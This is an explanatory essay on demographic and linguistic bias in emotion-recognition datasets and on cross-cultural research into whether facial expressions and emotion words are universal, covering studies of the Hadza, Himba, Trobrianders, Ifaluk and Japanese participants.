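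Fourteen of the 26 datasets gave no information about participants' race or ethnic background. The face datasets did better than the others, and nine of the eleven included more than one ethnic group. But where researchers had reported the exact mix, Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga found very few Black or Latino participants. The Cohn-Kanade collection was 81% Euro-American, 13% Afro-American and 6% "other". Most datasets had similar numbers of men and women, but they were much less balanced by age. The average age was between 20 and 30 in 13 of the 14 papers that gave one, probably because the researchers had recruited their own students. One dataset of 180 people ranged from age 5 to 75, but only about ten were in its older group.

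These figures may make the datasets look more diverse than they are. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga counted ethnic groups in four categories: Asian, Black, Latino and White. A student from Osaka and a farmer from rural Pakistan would both count as Asian. Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch had criticised Henrich and colleagues for similarly grouping together "small-scale societies", arguing that these can differ from each other as much as they differ from the West. A dataset of students at one American university could also include all four ethnic categories even if every person in it were WEIRD.

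A larger survey, *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, found a similar imbalance across 130 collections of emotional faces and voices. Age and ethnoracial background were the most skewed characteristics, while gender was largely balanced. Researchers had reported demographic information rarely and inconsistently, so the real imbalance is hard to measure.

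Collections of pictures from the web usually have no demographic information about the people in them. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga had to leave them out of their audit because nobody had recruited those people or asked who they were. That excludes datasets like FER2013 and AffectNet, which are far larger than any laboratory dataset. AffectNet has about 400 hand-labelled photographs for every person in the audit.

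Pooling datasets doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in who they include. If every dataset lacks people over 80, the combined one lacks them too, and its size may make the gap easier to miss. The makers of the original Cohn-Kanade collection warned in 2000 that facial features vary with sex, age and race, and recommended large and diverse samples. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga concluded that the field had not made much progress towards collecting such samples.

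Even less is known about the annotators. The survey of 130 collections found that information about them was generally lacking, so JAFFE is unusual in that its raters are known. Many projects now hire annotators online, which could bring in a wider range of people. Samuel Gosling and colleagues made a similar case for recruiting psychology participants online in their commentary on Henrich's article. Of 564,502 people who had completed an online personality questionnaire, 20% lived outside the West, compared with 4% of participants in Arnett's count. Henrich and colleagues welcomed the idea but replied that internet users in poorer countries tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours. At the time, under 7% of Africans were online. Many more are now, so the objection is somewhat weaker, but people who do paid labelling work in English may still be unusual in their communities.

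A test set made up mostly of people like those in the training data can hide a program's poor performance on everyone else. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test faces belong to such people, and the program matches the stored label for 90% of them but for only half of the other 50. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which looks fine. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would expose the difference, but only if someone has recorded which group each person belongs to.

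### More faces, same words

The usual remedy for a skewed dataset is to add faces from the missing groups. This makes the images more representative, but it doesn't change the list of emotion words or the annotators.

In an invented example, a company wants its program to work in a community where people often smile when they are embarrassed. It photographs 1,000 smiling members of the community for a test set and asks them how they felt. Six hundred say they were happy and 400 say they were embarrassed. The company ignores these answers and sends the pictures to its usual annotators, who live elsewhere and label all 1,000 "happy".

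At first the program has been trained on few faces like these. It labels 800 of the 1,000 "happy" and gives the rest various other labels, so it scores 80%. The company then trains it on thousands more pictures from the community, labelled by the same annotators. Now the program labels every smile "happy" and scores 100%.

Some of this improvement is real. If the early mistakes fell evenly on everyone, only 480 of the 600 happy people got the right label before the retraining, and now they all do. But all 400 embarrassed people were mislabelled before the retraining and still are. The score is perfect anyway because the test labels contain the same mistake.

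The company could hire in-group annotators, people from the community whose expressions they are labelling. These annotators might recognise many of the embarrassed smiles, but none of Ekman's six words would be a good label for them, so the company would also have to add "embarrassed" to the list. It would have to relabel the test set too. Otherwise a new program that labelled every person correctly would score 60% against the old labels, and the company would probably keep the old program.

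### More languages, same words

Research on emotion in text has been similarly narrow. In *The Paradox of Multilingual Emotion Detection*, De Bruyne (2023) counted the papers presented between 2011 and 2022 at WASSA, a workshop on software that analyses opinion and emotion in writing. Only about a third dealt with any language other than English, and that share did not rise. Many papers did not name the language they used, which was almost always English.

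The number of languages jumped in 2021 and 2022, mostly because three papers covered 18, 19 and 27 languages. The papers used multilingual models, which are trained on text in many languages and can apply what they learn from one to another. De Bruyne finds this paradoxical, because the method seems inclusive but treats emotions as the same in every language.

She discusses three multilingual projects that show how this happens. XED, a collection of film subtitles in 32 languages, copied emotion labels from English lines to their translations, so a translated line could get a label without any speaker of that language judging its emotion. XLM-EMO merged existing datasets in 19 languages and discarded every text that didn't fit anger, fear, joy or sadness. Universal Joy has the advantage of using no outside annotators, because its labels come from the "feeling" tags that Facebook users had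 attached to their own posts. But it then reduced 27 tags to five categories, in the same way for all 18 languages, so researchers still decided what the users' labels meant.

In experiments with Universal Joy, training on several languages raised accuracy when the researchers had little text in the language they were testing, but not when they had plenty. De Bruyne questions what this accuracy measures, since the answers counted as correct are categories that may not fit the language. She accepts multilingual models as a compromise where data is scarce. Otherwise she would prefer a separate dataset for each language, with texts by native speakers and labels that native speakers choose from their own emotion words. That would address the problems with the texts, the annotators and the word list together, but it would make programs for different languages harder to compare.

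### Untested is not false

De Bruyne also writes that the claim of universality for Ekman's emotions "has been disproved". Counts of participants, faces or languages show only that a claim about everyone was based on studies of some people and is untested for the rest, which doesn't disprove it.

Findings from one population often hold for all humans, but studying that population alone can't show which ones do. A doctor who had examined only Europeans would be right to conclude that people everywhere normally have two kidneys, but wrong to conclude that everyone's pupils widen under water. Henrich and colleagues describe the Moken, who live on islands off Burma and gather food from the sea floor. Moken children narrow their pupils under water and see more than twice as sharply there as European children do. To find out whether facial expressions are shared by all humans or differ between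 populations, researchers have to compare people from different cultures directly.

A narrow sample can, however, be enough to refute a universal claim. Henrich and colleagues defend some research on Western students on these grounds, since a theory about all humans is contradicted by any group that doesn't fit it. In the corridor experiment, few of the surprised participants made the expected face, which is a problem for basic emotion theory wherever they came from. Their nationality would have mattered much more if they had all made that face, because people elsewhere might not have done the same.

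The burden of proof also depends on who makes the claim. A psychologist can reasonably treat it as an open question whether expressions are universal. But a company that sells a program for use on job applicants in Nairobi implicitly claims that it works on them, and a lack of evidence that it fails is a poor reason to buy it.

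## Whether people in different cultures see the same emotions in the same faces

Researchers have compared cultures many times since the 1960s, usually by showing the same photographs of faces to people in several countries and asking what emotion they see. Much of the argument over the results is about how the researchers asked the question.

### Choosing from a list

Ekman's 1969 study and most of the research that followed used forced-choice tests, in which people must match a face to one word from a short list. In *Facial Expressions*, Ekman (1999) brought together results from 21 countries, ten of them outside the West. Viewers had chosen from lists of six to ten emotion words. In every country, most viewers chose the intended word for the happy, sad and disgusted faces. A majority did so for surprise in 20 countries, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the six exceptions, the intended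 word was still the most common answer.

James Russell argued in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* (1994) that the method partly produced this agreement. He objected to the fixed list, to having the same viewers judge every face, and to posed, preselected photographs.

A viewer who thinks a face looks frustrated can't say so if "frustration" isn't among the answers offered. When Russell showed people a standard expression of anger and included "frustration" among the options, only 12.5% on average chose "anger". With other lists of options, most viewers called the same expression contempt or disgust. When a large majority chooses "anger", it may therefore only be because that was the best word available.

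People who judge a series of faces can also work by elimination. Russell describes experiments in which children and adults matched several familiar expressions to familiar words and then had to label a new face. They agreed that it showed "pax", a made-up word they had not yet used, although no such emotion exists.

Ekman replied that people would have scattered their answers if the words had nothing to do with the faces. That is true, but it is also consistent with Russell's view that people everywhere can see roughly whether someone feels good or bad (valence) and how worked up they are (arousal). Someone guessing at random among six words would pick the intended one about 17% of the time. A viewer who sees only that someone is upset and agitated might narrow the list to "anger" and "fear", and would then be right half the time without having recognised either emotion.

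Ekman's better argument is that people still largely agree when they use their own words. Besides Izard's results, he cited a study by Jerry Boucher and Gary Carlson that included the Temuan, an aboriginal group in Malaysia. He also cited one of Russell's own studies, in which Greeks, Japanese and English-speaking Canadians chose their own words for faces showing six emotions. Each group's most common word was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the fearful face, which the Japanese most often called surprised. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) considered the objection to forced choice answered. For literate countries that seems mostly right, although Ekman acknowledged that Izard, Boucher and Carlson had reported little about how they sorted people's words into categories.

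Ekman also wrote that a face most people in one country call angry and most people in another call afraid would count against his view, and that no such reversal had occurred in the 21 countries. But his own 1989 work with David Matsumoto came close to finding one. Americans called a set of faces afraid 71% of the time, while Japanese viewers called them afraid 31% of the time and surprised about half the time.

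### Correcting for an overused word

Someone who answers "fear" to every photograph will get all the fearful faces right. The psychologist Hugh Wagner proposed a correction for this in *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior* (1993). He found that almost all the papers from 1979 to 1991 that reported results for separate categories had used an unsuitable measure of accuracy, the wrong level of chance or a misapplied statistical test. His alternative, the unbiased hit rate, is

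$$H_u = \frac{a^2}{n \times r}$$

where $a$ is the number of hits, $n$ is the number of faces that show the target emotion, and $r$ is the number of times viewers used the word for any face.

Suppose a test has 120 faces, 20 for each of six emotions. A viewer calls 12 of the 20 fearful faces "fear", which is an ordinary hit rate of 60%. But she also calls 18 other faces "fear", so only 12 of her 30 "fear" answers, or 40%, are correct. Her unbiased hit rate is the product of these two percentages, 0.24. If she had called only those 12 fearful faces "fear", it would have been 0.60.

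A score of 0.24 is well above the score of about 0.04 that she would get by using the word 30 times at random. But the score doesn't show which faces she wrongly labeled as fear, so a full table of answers is needed. She might have given all 18 wrong answers to surprised faces, which would suggest that she doesn't separate fear from surprise, or spread them over the other five categories. The correction also can't detect answers reached by elimination, because a group that matched every new face to "pax" this way would get a perfect score.

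### Tests in remote societies

People in 21 literate countries might agree because they have seen the same films and magazines. To rule out this explanation, Ekman went to Papua New Guinea in 1967 to study the South Fore, most of whom, he wrote, had seen few or no outsiders. A translator told each person a short story and asked them to point to the face that fitted it. They generally chose the expected faces, but did not distinguish fear from surprise. Ekman also filmed some of them acting out the stories. Americans who watched the films identified the emotions, except for fear and surprise.

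Critics have questioned how isolated the Fore were and whether the researchers hinted at the answers. Ekman replied that the reports of hinting came from Sorenson, who had been present only for an earlier study, before the team introduced precautions. He admitted that nobody can prove there were no hints.

Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, found only three papers before 2008 that had formally tested whether people in small-scale societies see the six emotions in faces, all published between 1969 and 1971. They counted eleven experiments since then, in six societies. Four fitted the view that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. In the other seven, people gave the faces substantially different meanings.

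One of the seven was a study that Maria Gendron published with Barrett and others in 2014. Its participants included the Himba, who herd animals and farm in north-western Namibia. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that Gendron spent 38 days there over two visits and gave people 36 photographs of faces. She asked them to sort the pictures into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same way. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* notes that the pictures included neutral faces and the instructions did not include emotion words, so participants could not match faces to words by elimination.

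Americans sorted the faces into roughly the piles that basic emotion theory predicts. The Himba put most of the smiling faces together, and most of the wide-eyed ones, but otherwise mixed faces meant to show different emotions. They also tended to describe the faces as "laughing" or "looking" instead of happy or afraid. Other participants from both groups sorted the faces with emotion words as a guide, and their piles were closer to the predicted pattern, though the two groups still differed substantially. Emotion words therefore seem to create some of the agreement that forced-choice studies find, even among Americans.

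Carlos Crivelli, Sergio Jarillo and their colleagues asked 68 children and adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea to point to the person who felt a named emotion, and compared them with 113 young people in Spain (*Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies*, 2016). The Spanish participants picked the expected face on at least 83% of trials for every emotion. The Trobrianders picked the smile for happiness on 58% of trials, but the expected face on no more than 46% for any other emotion. This was a forced-choice test, so that method alone can't guarantee high agreement.

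In a companion study, the same team asked Trobriand adolescents which face was threatening. They tended to choose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western viewers call fear, while Spaniards chose the scowl. The Trobrianders also often matched the gasping face to anger. This is very nearly the reversal that Ekman had said never happened. The Trobrianders could have seen fear in the gasping face and still called it threatening, since a frightened person can be dangerous, but that wouldn't explain why they matched it to anger. The difference has moral consequences because people usually try to calm someone who is frightened and defend themselves against someone who is threatening them.

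Suttie (2017) collected objections from other emotion researchers. Disa Sauter doubted that Crivelli's findings were consistent with one another. Jessica Tracy thought the findings couldn't outweigh the many studies that support universality. She added that people blind from birth can produce a recognisable display of pride. Her example concerns how people express emotion, though, and doesn't explain why Trobrianders would see a threat in a gasping face.

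### The Hadza

The Hadza of northern Tanzania live in small, mobile camps and get much of their food by hunting and gathering. If facial expressions evolved to help people in such conditions, the Hadza should recognise them. Gendron and colleagues showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza and 45 American adults and asked what each person was feeling, without giving them a list of emotions. The Americans used the expected emotion word or a synonym 73% of the time and the Hadza 24% of the time.

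The Hadza figure may slightly understate the support for basic emotion theory. Participants often described what the person was doing, and 18 of the 43 said that the pouting face, meant to show sadness, was crying. Crying is close to sadness, but it didn't count as the expected word. But 17% also saw crying in the wrinkled nose meant to show disgust. The Hadza language may also have made the task harder, since the researchers found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary.

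About 67% of the Hadza and 69% of the Americans called the scowl angry. But the Hadza also called other faces angry 33 times, including eleven times for the pout and nine for the gasp, whereas the Americans did so once. Wagner's formula, applied to these counts, gives about 0.31 for the Hadza and 0.67 for the Americans. Gendron and colleagues suggest that "angry" may be one of the few emotion words available, or that the Hadza may show anger with a wider range of faces.

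In their other experiment, 48 Hadza heard a short story that named an emotion and then chose between two faces, so guessing would be right half the time. When the wrong face differed from the right one in pleasantness, as a smile differs from a scowl, the Hadza chose correctly on 77% to 80% of trials. When both faces were equally unpleasant and agitated, this fell to 64%. Americans were correct on 87% of those trials, which suggests that the Americans were using more than how pleasant or agitated the faces looked.

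In the difficult trials, the Hadza chose the expected face 72% of the time for fear, 61% for anger and 59% for disgust. After an adjustment for schooling and knowledge of Swahili, the figures were 65%, 58% and 60%, and only fear was still clearly above chance. Gendron and colleagues discount the fear result because only three people in the free-labelling test had called the gasping face afraid, and because studies in other small-scale societies hadn't found the same thing. They may be right, but the result is still evidence for the universalist view. The comparison with Americans is also skewed, because at least 75% of an American test group had already agreed on the emotion in every photograph.

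### What observers expect to see

When people sort photographs by emotion, the set may not include the expression they would recognise best. Rachael Jack and colleagues avoided this problem in 2012 with a technique called reverse correlation. They covered a neutral face with random visual noise and asked people which emotion it showed. On some trials the noise happened to make the mouth look slightly wider or the brows slightly lower. The researchers could then average the noise from all the trials on which a person answered "fear" to produce a picture of the fearful face that person had in mind.

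The faces that Western observers had in mind differed mainly around the eyebrows and mouth, while the eyes and the direction of gaze mattered more for East Asian observers. This fitted an earlier eye-tracking study in which Western viewers looked at both the eyes and the mouth to recognise an expression, whereas East Asian viewers looked mainly at the eyes (summarised in Yan, Young and Andrews, 2017).

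The method still made people choose from the usual emotion words, and it measures the expressions they expect, which may differ from those the people around them make. But it found differences even between industrialised societies that have plenty of access to each other's films. If labels come from annotators who rely on the mouth, a program may learn to ignore cues around the eyes that East Asian viewers consider important.

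### The case for shared expressions

There is much more evidence from industrialised countries, and most of it supports some degree of universality. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined the results of many earlier studies and found that people recognised emotions across cultures more often than expected by chance. People also did better when the person showing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group, an effect called the in-group advantage. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

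One explanation is that expressions have dialects. According to *Vocal communication across cultures*, a review about voices, small differences in style build up among people who interact with each other, as accents do. The review also suggests that these differences have a limit, since a frown is unlikely ever to work as a smile.

Researchers can easily mistake other differences between groups for an in-group advantage. If Americans and Japanese both judge only American faces and the Americans do better, the Americans might just be more used to such tests. To rule this out, both groups need to judge both American and Japanese faces. If the advantage is real, even someone who accepts basic emotion theory has a good reason to hire in-group annotators.

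In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, along with the situations in which they occurred, such as weddings and sporting competitions. About 70% of the associations between expressions and situations were the same across 12 regions. Nobody had to sort photographs or read a list, and the videos covered far more of the world than any earlier study. But they left out people who don't appear in online videos, and the Hadza presumably appear in very few.

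In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) then asked whether faces go with the same feelings in different countries. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short clips of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes. After each clip, participants chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, mostly from North America and Europe, while the Japanese one had only 61, who each watched many more clips.

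American raters and a neural network scored the faces for dozens of emotions. The researchers then used these scores to predict how people had felt on average about each clip. With enough faces per clip, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With one person's recording, it was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. The lower figures are the relevant ones for most commercial software, which has to work with one person's face.

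When the researchers fitted their model to Americans and applied it to Japanese faces, the correlation was 0.01, meaning that the model was useless. They then adjusted for how strongly people in each country tend to move their faces, by standardising each score:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a person's score, $\mu$ is the average in their country and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores there vary. Suppose smiles average 20 points in Japan with a standard deviation of 5, and 40 in the United States with a standard deviation of 10. A Japanese smile of 25 and an American smile of 50 then both become 1, because each is one standard deviation above its country's average. Without the adjustment, the Japanese smile would look weaker than an average American one.

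After this adjustment, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.67. The researchers estimate that the United States and Japan shared 16% of the variation in what expressions meant before the adjustment and 81% after it. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. Cowen and colleagues conclude that facial movements have largely the same meaning in these places but that people show them with different intensity, much as Ekman's display rules would predict.

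This is probably the best evidence for universality among industrialised countries, but it also means that a program sold everywhere would need adjusting for each culture. To make the adjustment, a company needs recordings of many people from each culture and has to know which culture the person on camera belongs to. It isn't clear which culture's average would suit someone who grew up in Osaka and has lived in Chicago for twenty years. The study is also limited because the researchers asked participants in both countries to react expressively, so some may have made the faces they thought they should.

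### Whose labels the network learned

The neural network used to score faces in the 2024 study was trained on YouTube clips labelled by English speakers in India. Critics of this kind of research object that those labels may influence the results. In the 2021 study, a face counted as amused if it resembled faces that the annotators called amused, whichever country it came from. Finding such faces at parties in both Brazil and Korea would show that similar faces occur in similar situations, but not that Koreans would describe those faces as amused.

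Cowen and colleagues answer that the network receives only the pixels of the face and that the 2024 study compares its scores with what participants said about their own feelings. If the labels were meaningless in Japan, the scores could not have predicted what Japanese participants said they felt. The researchers could predict at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling from faces. They argue that labels from Japanese annotators might reveal more kinds but couldn't remove any of the 12. They also measured muscle movements with another network, which was trained partly on images that expert coders had marked for action units instead of emotions. The patterns of movement that went with the 12 kinds of feeling were very similar in the two countries, with a correlation of 0.84.

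The reply supports the claim that some expressions are shared, but it works less well for the claim that 81% of their meaning is shared, because English labels may miss exactly the movements that differ. Similarly, a linguist who transcribed Mandarin and Vietnamese in the plain English alphabet would find real similarities but lose the tones. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the study to measure what cultures have in common, and that another approach might have found more differences.

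Researchers on both sides have mostly found what their theories led them to expect. Barrett co-authored the Himba and Hadza studies, Russell co-authored the Trobriand ones, and Keltner co-authored Cowen's. An experiment that the two sides designed together would be more convincing, though the pattern is no reason to dismiss any of the existing results.

### Emotion by emotion

The two sides already agree on more than their argument suggests. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) cites a survey in which 88% of emotion researchers accepted that there is compelling evidence for universals in at least some aspect of emotion. Cowen and colleagues reject the idea that each emotion has a single identifying face. How much the two sides can agree on depends on the emotion. The table compares Ekman's forced-choice results with the free labels from the Hadza study.

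| Emotion | Countries, out of 21, where most people chose the expected word | Hadza who used the expected word | Americans who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18 | 67% | 69% |
| Fear | 19 | 7% | 67% |
| Surprise | 20 | 15% | 76% |
| Sadness | 21 | 12% | 76% |
| Disgust | 21 | 0% | 69% |
| Happiness | 21 | 44% | 78% |

Of the emotions tested, anger was matched to its expected face least often in Ekman's countries and most often among the Hadza. Both sides of the debate can accept that people in very different societies often see anger in a scowl, and they should also be able to accept that people see anger in other faces. Even in Cowen's 2024 study, anger and sadness shared a single facial pattern, so the researchers' scores did not reliably separate them.

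People in many places, including Japan and Papua New Guinea, find it hard to tell fear from surprise in faces. Most viewers would probably agree that a wide-eyed person has noticed something. The Hadza results give some support for linking the gasping face to fear, but the Trobriand results are a strong reason not to assume that link holds everywhere.

For sadness, people in industrialised countries reliably choose the expected word, and many Hadza saw someone crying. These responses are a reasonable basis for agreement, but a pout without tears is not proof of grief. The contrast is greatest for disgust. Most viewers in all 21 countries chose it for the wrinkled nose, but no Hadza participant used the word. A small vocabulary doesn't seem to explain this, because the Hadza also did little better than chance when the story supplied the word.

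Happiness has the widest support as an emotion recognized across cultures, because nearly everyone tested has seen a smile as pleasant. It is less certain that they saw happiness in particular. The smile is usually the only pleasant face in these experiments, so viewers could identify it just as easily if they thought the person was relieved or proud. Russell once thought that people could at least tell from a face whether someone felt good or bad. He abandoned this view after experiments in which the situation affected even that judgement more than the face did, so a smile at a funeral may not look pleasant to anyone.

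## Emotion words that do not match across languages

Most experiments that compared cultures depended on a translator. In 1973 Ekman claimed that in every language and culture, "facial expressions are labeled with the same emotion terms", a line quoted in *Expressions for Emotions in Kilivila*, a study of the language of the Trobriand Islands. A translator can nearly always find a word for "anger", but people may use that word on different occasions from English speakers and draw different conclusions about the person it describes.

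### Anger that has to be justified

Translators usually render *song*, a word used on the Micronesian atoll of Ifaluk, as "justified anger". In *Situation Based Emotion Frames And The Cultural Construction of Emotions*, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz (1981) found that islanders explained the word by giving examples. People are *song* when they hear false gossip about themselves, when a pig eats the food they have just made, or when someone refuses them something they had a right to ask for. Typically, another person has broken a rule or violated a shared value, but the offence doesn't have to harm anyone. Walking upright in front of the men's house is taboo, and merely hearing that someone has done it can make a person *song*.

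The English word "anger" covers more than the Ifaluk word *song*. A man whose outboard motor won't start can be angry in English, but he is *song* only if somebody is to blame. Lutz quotes the psychologist Carroll Izard, who thought that people get angry when something, such as a rule or their own lack of ability, stops them from doing what they badly want to do. On Ifaluk, someone who chafes at a valid rule is *ngush* instead. Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples with little violence, mentions other Ifaluk words for annoyance at being ill and for the feeling caused by recurring minor irritations.

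Song therefore contains a moral judgement by definition. *Morality, Domination and Understandings of "Justifiable Anger" among the Ifaluk* (Lutz, 1990) describes its social effects. The offender usually learns through gossip that someone is song and becomes afraid of what that person may do. The prospect of making someone song encourages people to share and to speak quietly. The chiefs ultimately decide what is wrong, though people of lower rank can also invoke song against those above them. Violence is very rare on the island, and Lutz thinks song helps to prevent it. If a program's "angry" label were translated as "song", it would imply that somebody had done wrong, although the program would probably have no information about who it was or what they had done.

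Lutz contrasts the islanders' definitions with a study in which Americans ticked phrases that described their own anger. The most common choice, ticked by 72%, was that their blood pressure went up. The questions may explain part of this contrast, since asking people what anger is like invites them to talk about their bodies. But Lutz found the same emphasis on situations in the islanders' daily conversation, and in the reasons they gave for sorting emotion words into piles. She also accepts that the two systems overlap. One American textbook defined anger as the "illegitimate disappointment of legitimate expectations", which is quite close to song. English speakers often make a moral judgement when they call someone angry, but they can use the word without one.

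### Love, pity and loss

Lutz's book *Unnatural Emotions* translates another Ifaluk word, *fago*, as compassion, love and sadness together, and connects it with caring for people in need. On Simbo, in the Solomon Islands, *taru* means love but often includes some sadness. Undark's *A Psychologist Plumbs the Cultural Roots of Emotion* (2022) reports that an Australian researcher named Dureau encountered this difference after her daughter fell ill there. A Simbo woman tried to comfort Dureau by describing how her own young son had died of measles.

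Suppose an annotator has to label a mother who feels fago as she looks at her sick child. "Sadness" is the closest of Ekman's six words, but it leaves out the love. Rating the feeling from unpleasant to pleasant doesn't help much either. If the love and the sadness cancel out, her rating falls in the middle of the scale, like that of someone who feels nothing in particular.

The anthropologist Robert Levy, who spent two years in the Society Islands in the early 1960s, found that Tahitians had no word for grief. According to Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don't Have a Word for It*, people there felt the loss of someone they loved but described themselves as "sick", among other things. Levy called this kind of gap hypocognition. Other scholars have cited the Tahitians as a people without sadness, but Irish quotes Levy as writing in 1984 that the "central tendencies" behind emotion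 words are probably universal.

His evidence therefore concerns what people say more than what they feel. That is still a problem for software that reads text, which might find no emotion in "I have felt sick since my brother left". The word also affects how others respond to the speaker, because they may tell someone who is sick to rest and someone who is grieving to talk.

Adding a missing word to the list may not be enough. *What We Can Learn About Emotion by Talking With the Hadza* (Hoemann et al., 2023) compared how Hadza people and North Carolinians described events in their lives. The Hadza talked mainly about actions, bodily sensations, their surroundings, immediate needs and what other people were going through. The North Carolinians' accounts were much closer to what Western theories of emotion assume. An annotator looking for words that name inner feelings would find less to label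 in the Hadza accounts, however emotional the events were.

### English as the measuring language

Indian tradition has its own list of emotions. Stahelski, Radeke and Reavis (2023), in *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces*, summarise an experiment in which a Hindu dancer used her face, hands and body to perform ten classical emotions on video. The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, heroism, amusement, love, peace, sadness, shame and wonder. Viewers in India and the United States identified them accurately, with no significant difference between the two countries. Some viewers chose from a list and others answered freely.

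This is good evidence that people can recognise emotions across cultures, although a trained dancer using her whole body is much easier to read than a stranger's face. It is also evidence that Ekman's list could have been different, because Americans could recognise love, peace, heroism and shame, which have no close equivalent among his six. The word "heroism" also contains a moral judgement, since few people would call a fearless burglar heroic.

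Psychologists' emotion terms come overwhelmingly from English. Fiske (2019), in *The Lexical Fallacy in Emotion Research*, collected 255 emotion terms, many of them repeated, from ten influential sources. All but three were common English words, and those three came from other European languages. Fiske thinks researchers mistake everyday words for things that exist in the mind. He compares them to British and American scientists arguing about what blackbirds eat. Both sides could be right, because "blackbird" refers to different families of birds in the two countries.

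The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who grew up in Poland, made a similar objection in the 1980s. Polish has no exact equivalent of "disgust", and she asked whether Polish-speaking psychologists would have thought to include it among the fundamental emotions. When English is the standard, emotion words from other languages look like mixtures of English ones. The Ifaluk word fago, for example, becomes a mixture of love, compassion and sadness. A psychologist from Ifaluk could equally describe English "love" as an incomplete form of fago.

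Wierzbicka's solution is to define all emotion words, including the English ones, using a few simple meanings that she believes every language can express. NSM Approach, a website about her method, gives "good", "bad", "do", "happen", "know" and "want" as examples. In these terms, to be angry is roughly to feel something bad because someone did something bad. This definition usefully makes the moral judgement explicit, but it seems too narrow for English. People also get angry with objects such as printers, although they tend to talk as if the object had acted on purpose.

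### Shared words in 2,474 languages

Individual words like *song* may be unusual, and anthropologists have a reason to report the most striking ones. Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), looked for a broader pattern in 2,474 languages from 20 families. They used colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. English "funny", for example, means both humorous and odd (*From Text to Thought*). Persian has a word that covers grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. If speakers tend to share words between ideas they consider similar, Persian speakers probably see grief as similar to regret, while speakers of the Dargwa dialect see it as similar to anxiety.

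Jackson and colleagues built a network for each family, linking 24 emotion concepts by how many languages used one word for both. An algorithm then divided each network into clusters of closely linked concepts. To compare two families, one can go through all 276 pairs of concepts and count how often the families agree on whether the pair belongs together. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers used the adjusted Rand index:

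$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $A$ is the share of pairs on which the families agree and $E$ is the share expected by chance. A score of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two families agreed on 80% of pairs when chance would give 78%, they would score 0.09.

That was also the average score for emotions, while the same analysis of colour words gave 0.35. In Tai-Kadai languages, anxiety was close to fear, but in Austroasiatic languages it was closer to grief and regret. Anger was linked to envy in one family from the Caucasus, and to hate, "bad" and pride in Austronesian languages. Families that were nearer to each other had somewhat more similar clusters, as one would expect if people inherit or borrow ideas about emotion. However, distance explained only about 7% of the variation.

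The families were also similar in how they grouped emotions. The researchers asked 200 people online to rate the concepts on six scales and tested which ratings best predicted the clusters. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal in the other six. Languages seldom group pleasant and unpleasant emotions together, but some Austronesian languages have a single word for pity and love. The languages of Ifaluk and Simbo are Austronesian, so fago and taru are probably less unusual than they seem to English speakers.

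The study avoids posed faces and forced choices, and it covers far more of the world than any experiment could. But it relies on word lists, which may be incomplete, and two families can look different simply because nobody recorded enough of their vocabulary. When the researchers kept only the more robust comparisons, the average rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours, so the gap remained. Word lists may also hide real differences. If a list translates *song* as "anger", the analysis cannot detect the difference that Lutz described.

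A later study of the same kind provides some support for Wierzbicka. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, looked for the emotion concepts that share meaning with the most others and found four: "good", "want", "bad" and "love". All but "love" are among her simple meanings.

Other linguistic research has found much more agreement. Irish describes a 1999 study in which speakers of Chinese, English and Japanese gave basically similar meanings to 15 common emotion terms, with small but real differences. This is compatible with Jackson's results, because societies that speak those three languages have long translated each other's books and films. Mismatched emotion words are therefore less of a problem for a company that sells software only in Tokyo, Shanghai and New York than for one that sells it everywhere.

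### Kansei engineering

Engineers also started from different ideas of feeling. *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (White and Katsuno, 2022) compares two fields. One, affective computing, developed mainly in North America and Europe after Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed it in 1995. She wanted computers to recognise emotions, express them and perhaps in some sense have them. Much of the field adopted Ekman's theory.

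In Japan, Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University started a programme of "emotional engineering" in 1970, which he renamed kansei engineering in 1988. *Kansei* means roughly sensibility, or the capacity to be affected by things. Nagamachi wanted to translate people's feelings about a product into its design. An affective-computing researcher might try to tell from the face of a driver in a new car whether she is happy, while a kansei engineer would be more likely to ask her how the seat feels and then change the padding. In 2005 a committee of the Science Council of Japan described kansei as an ability to form relationships with other people and the environment, a view in which a feeling depends on what the person is dealing with.

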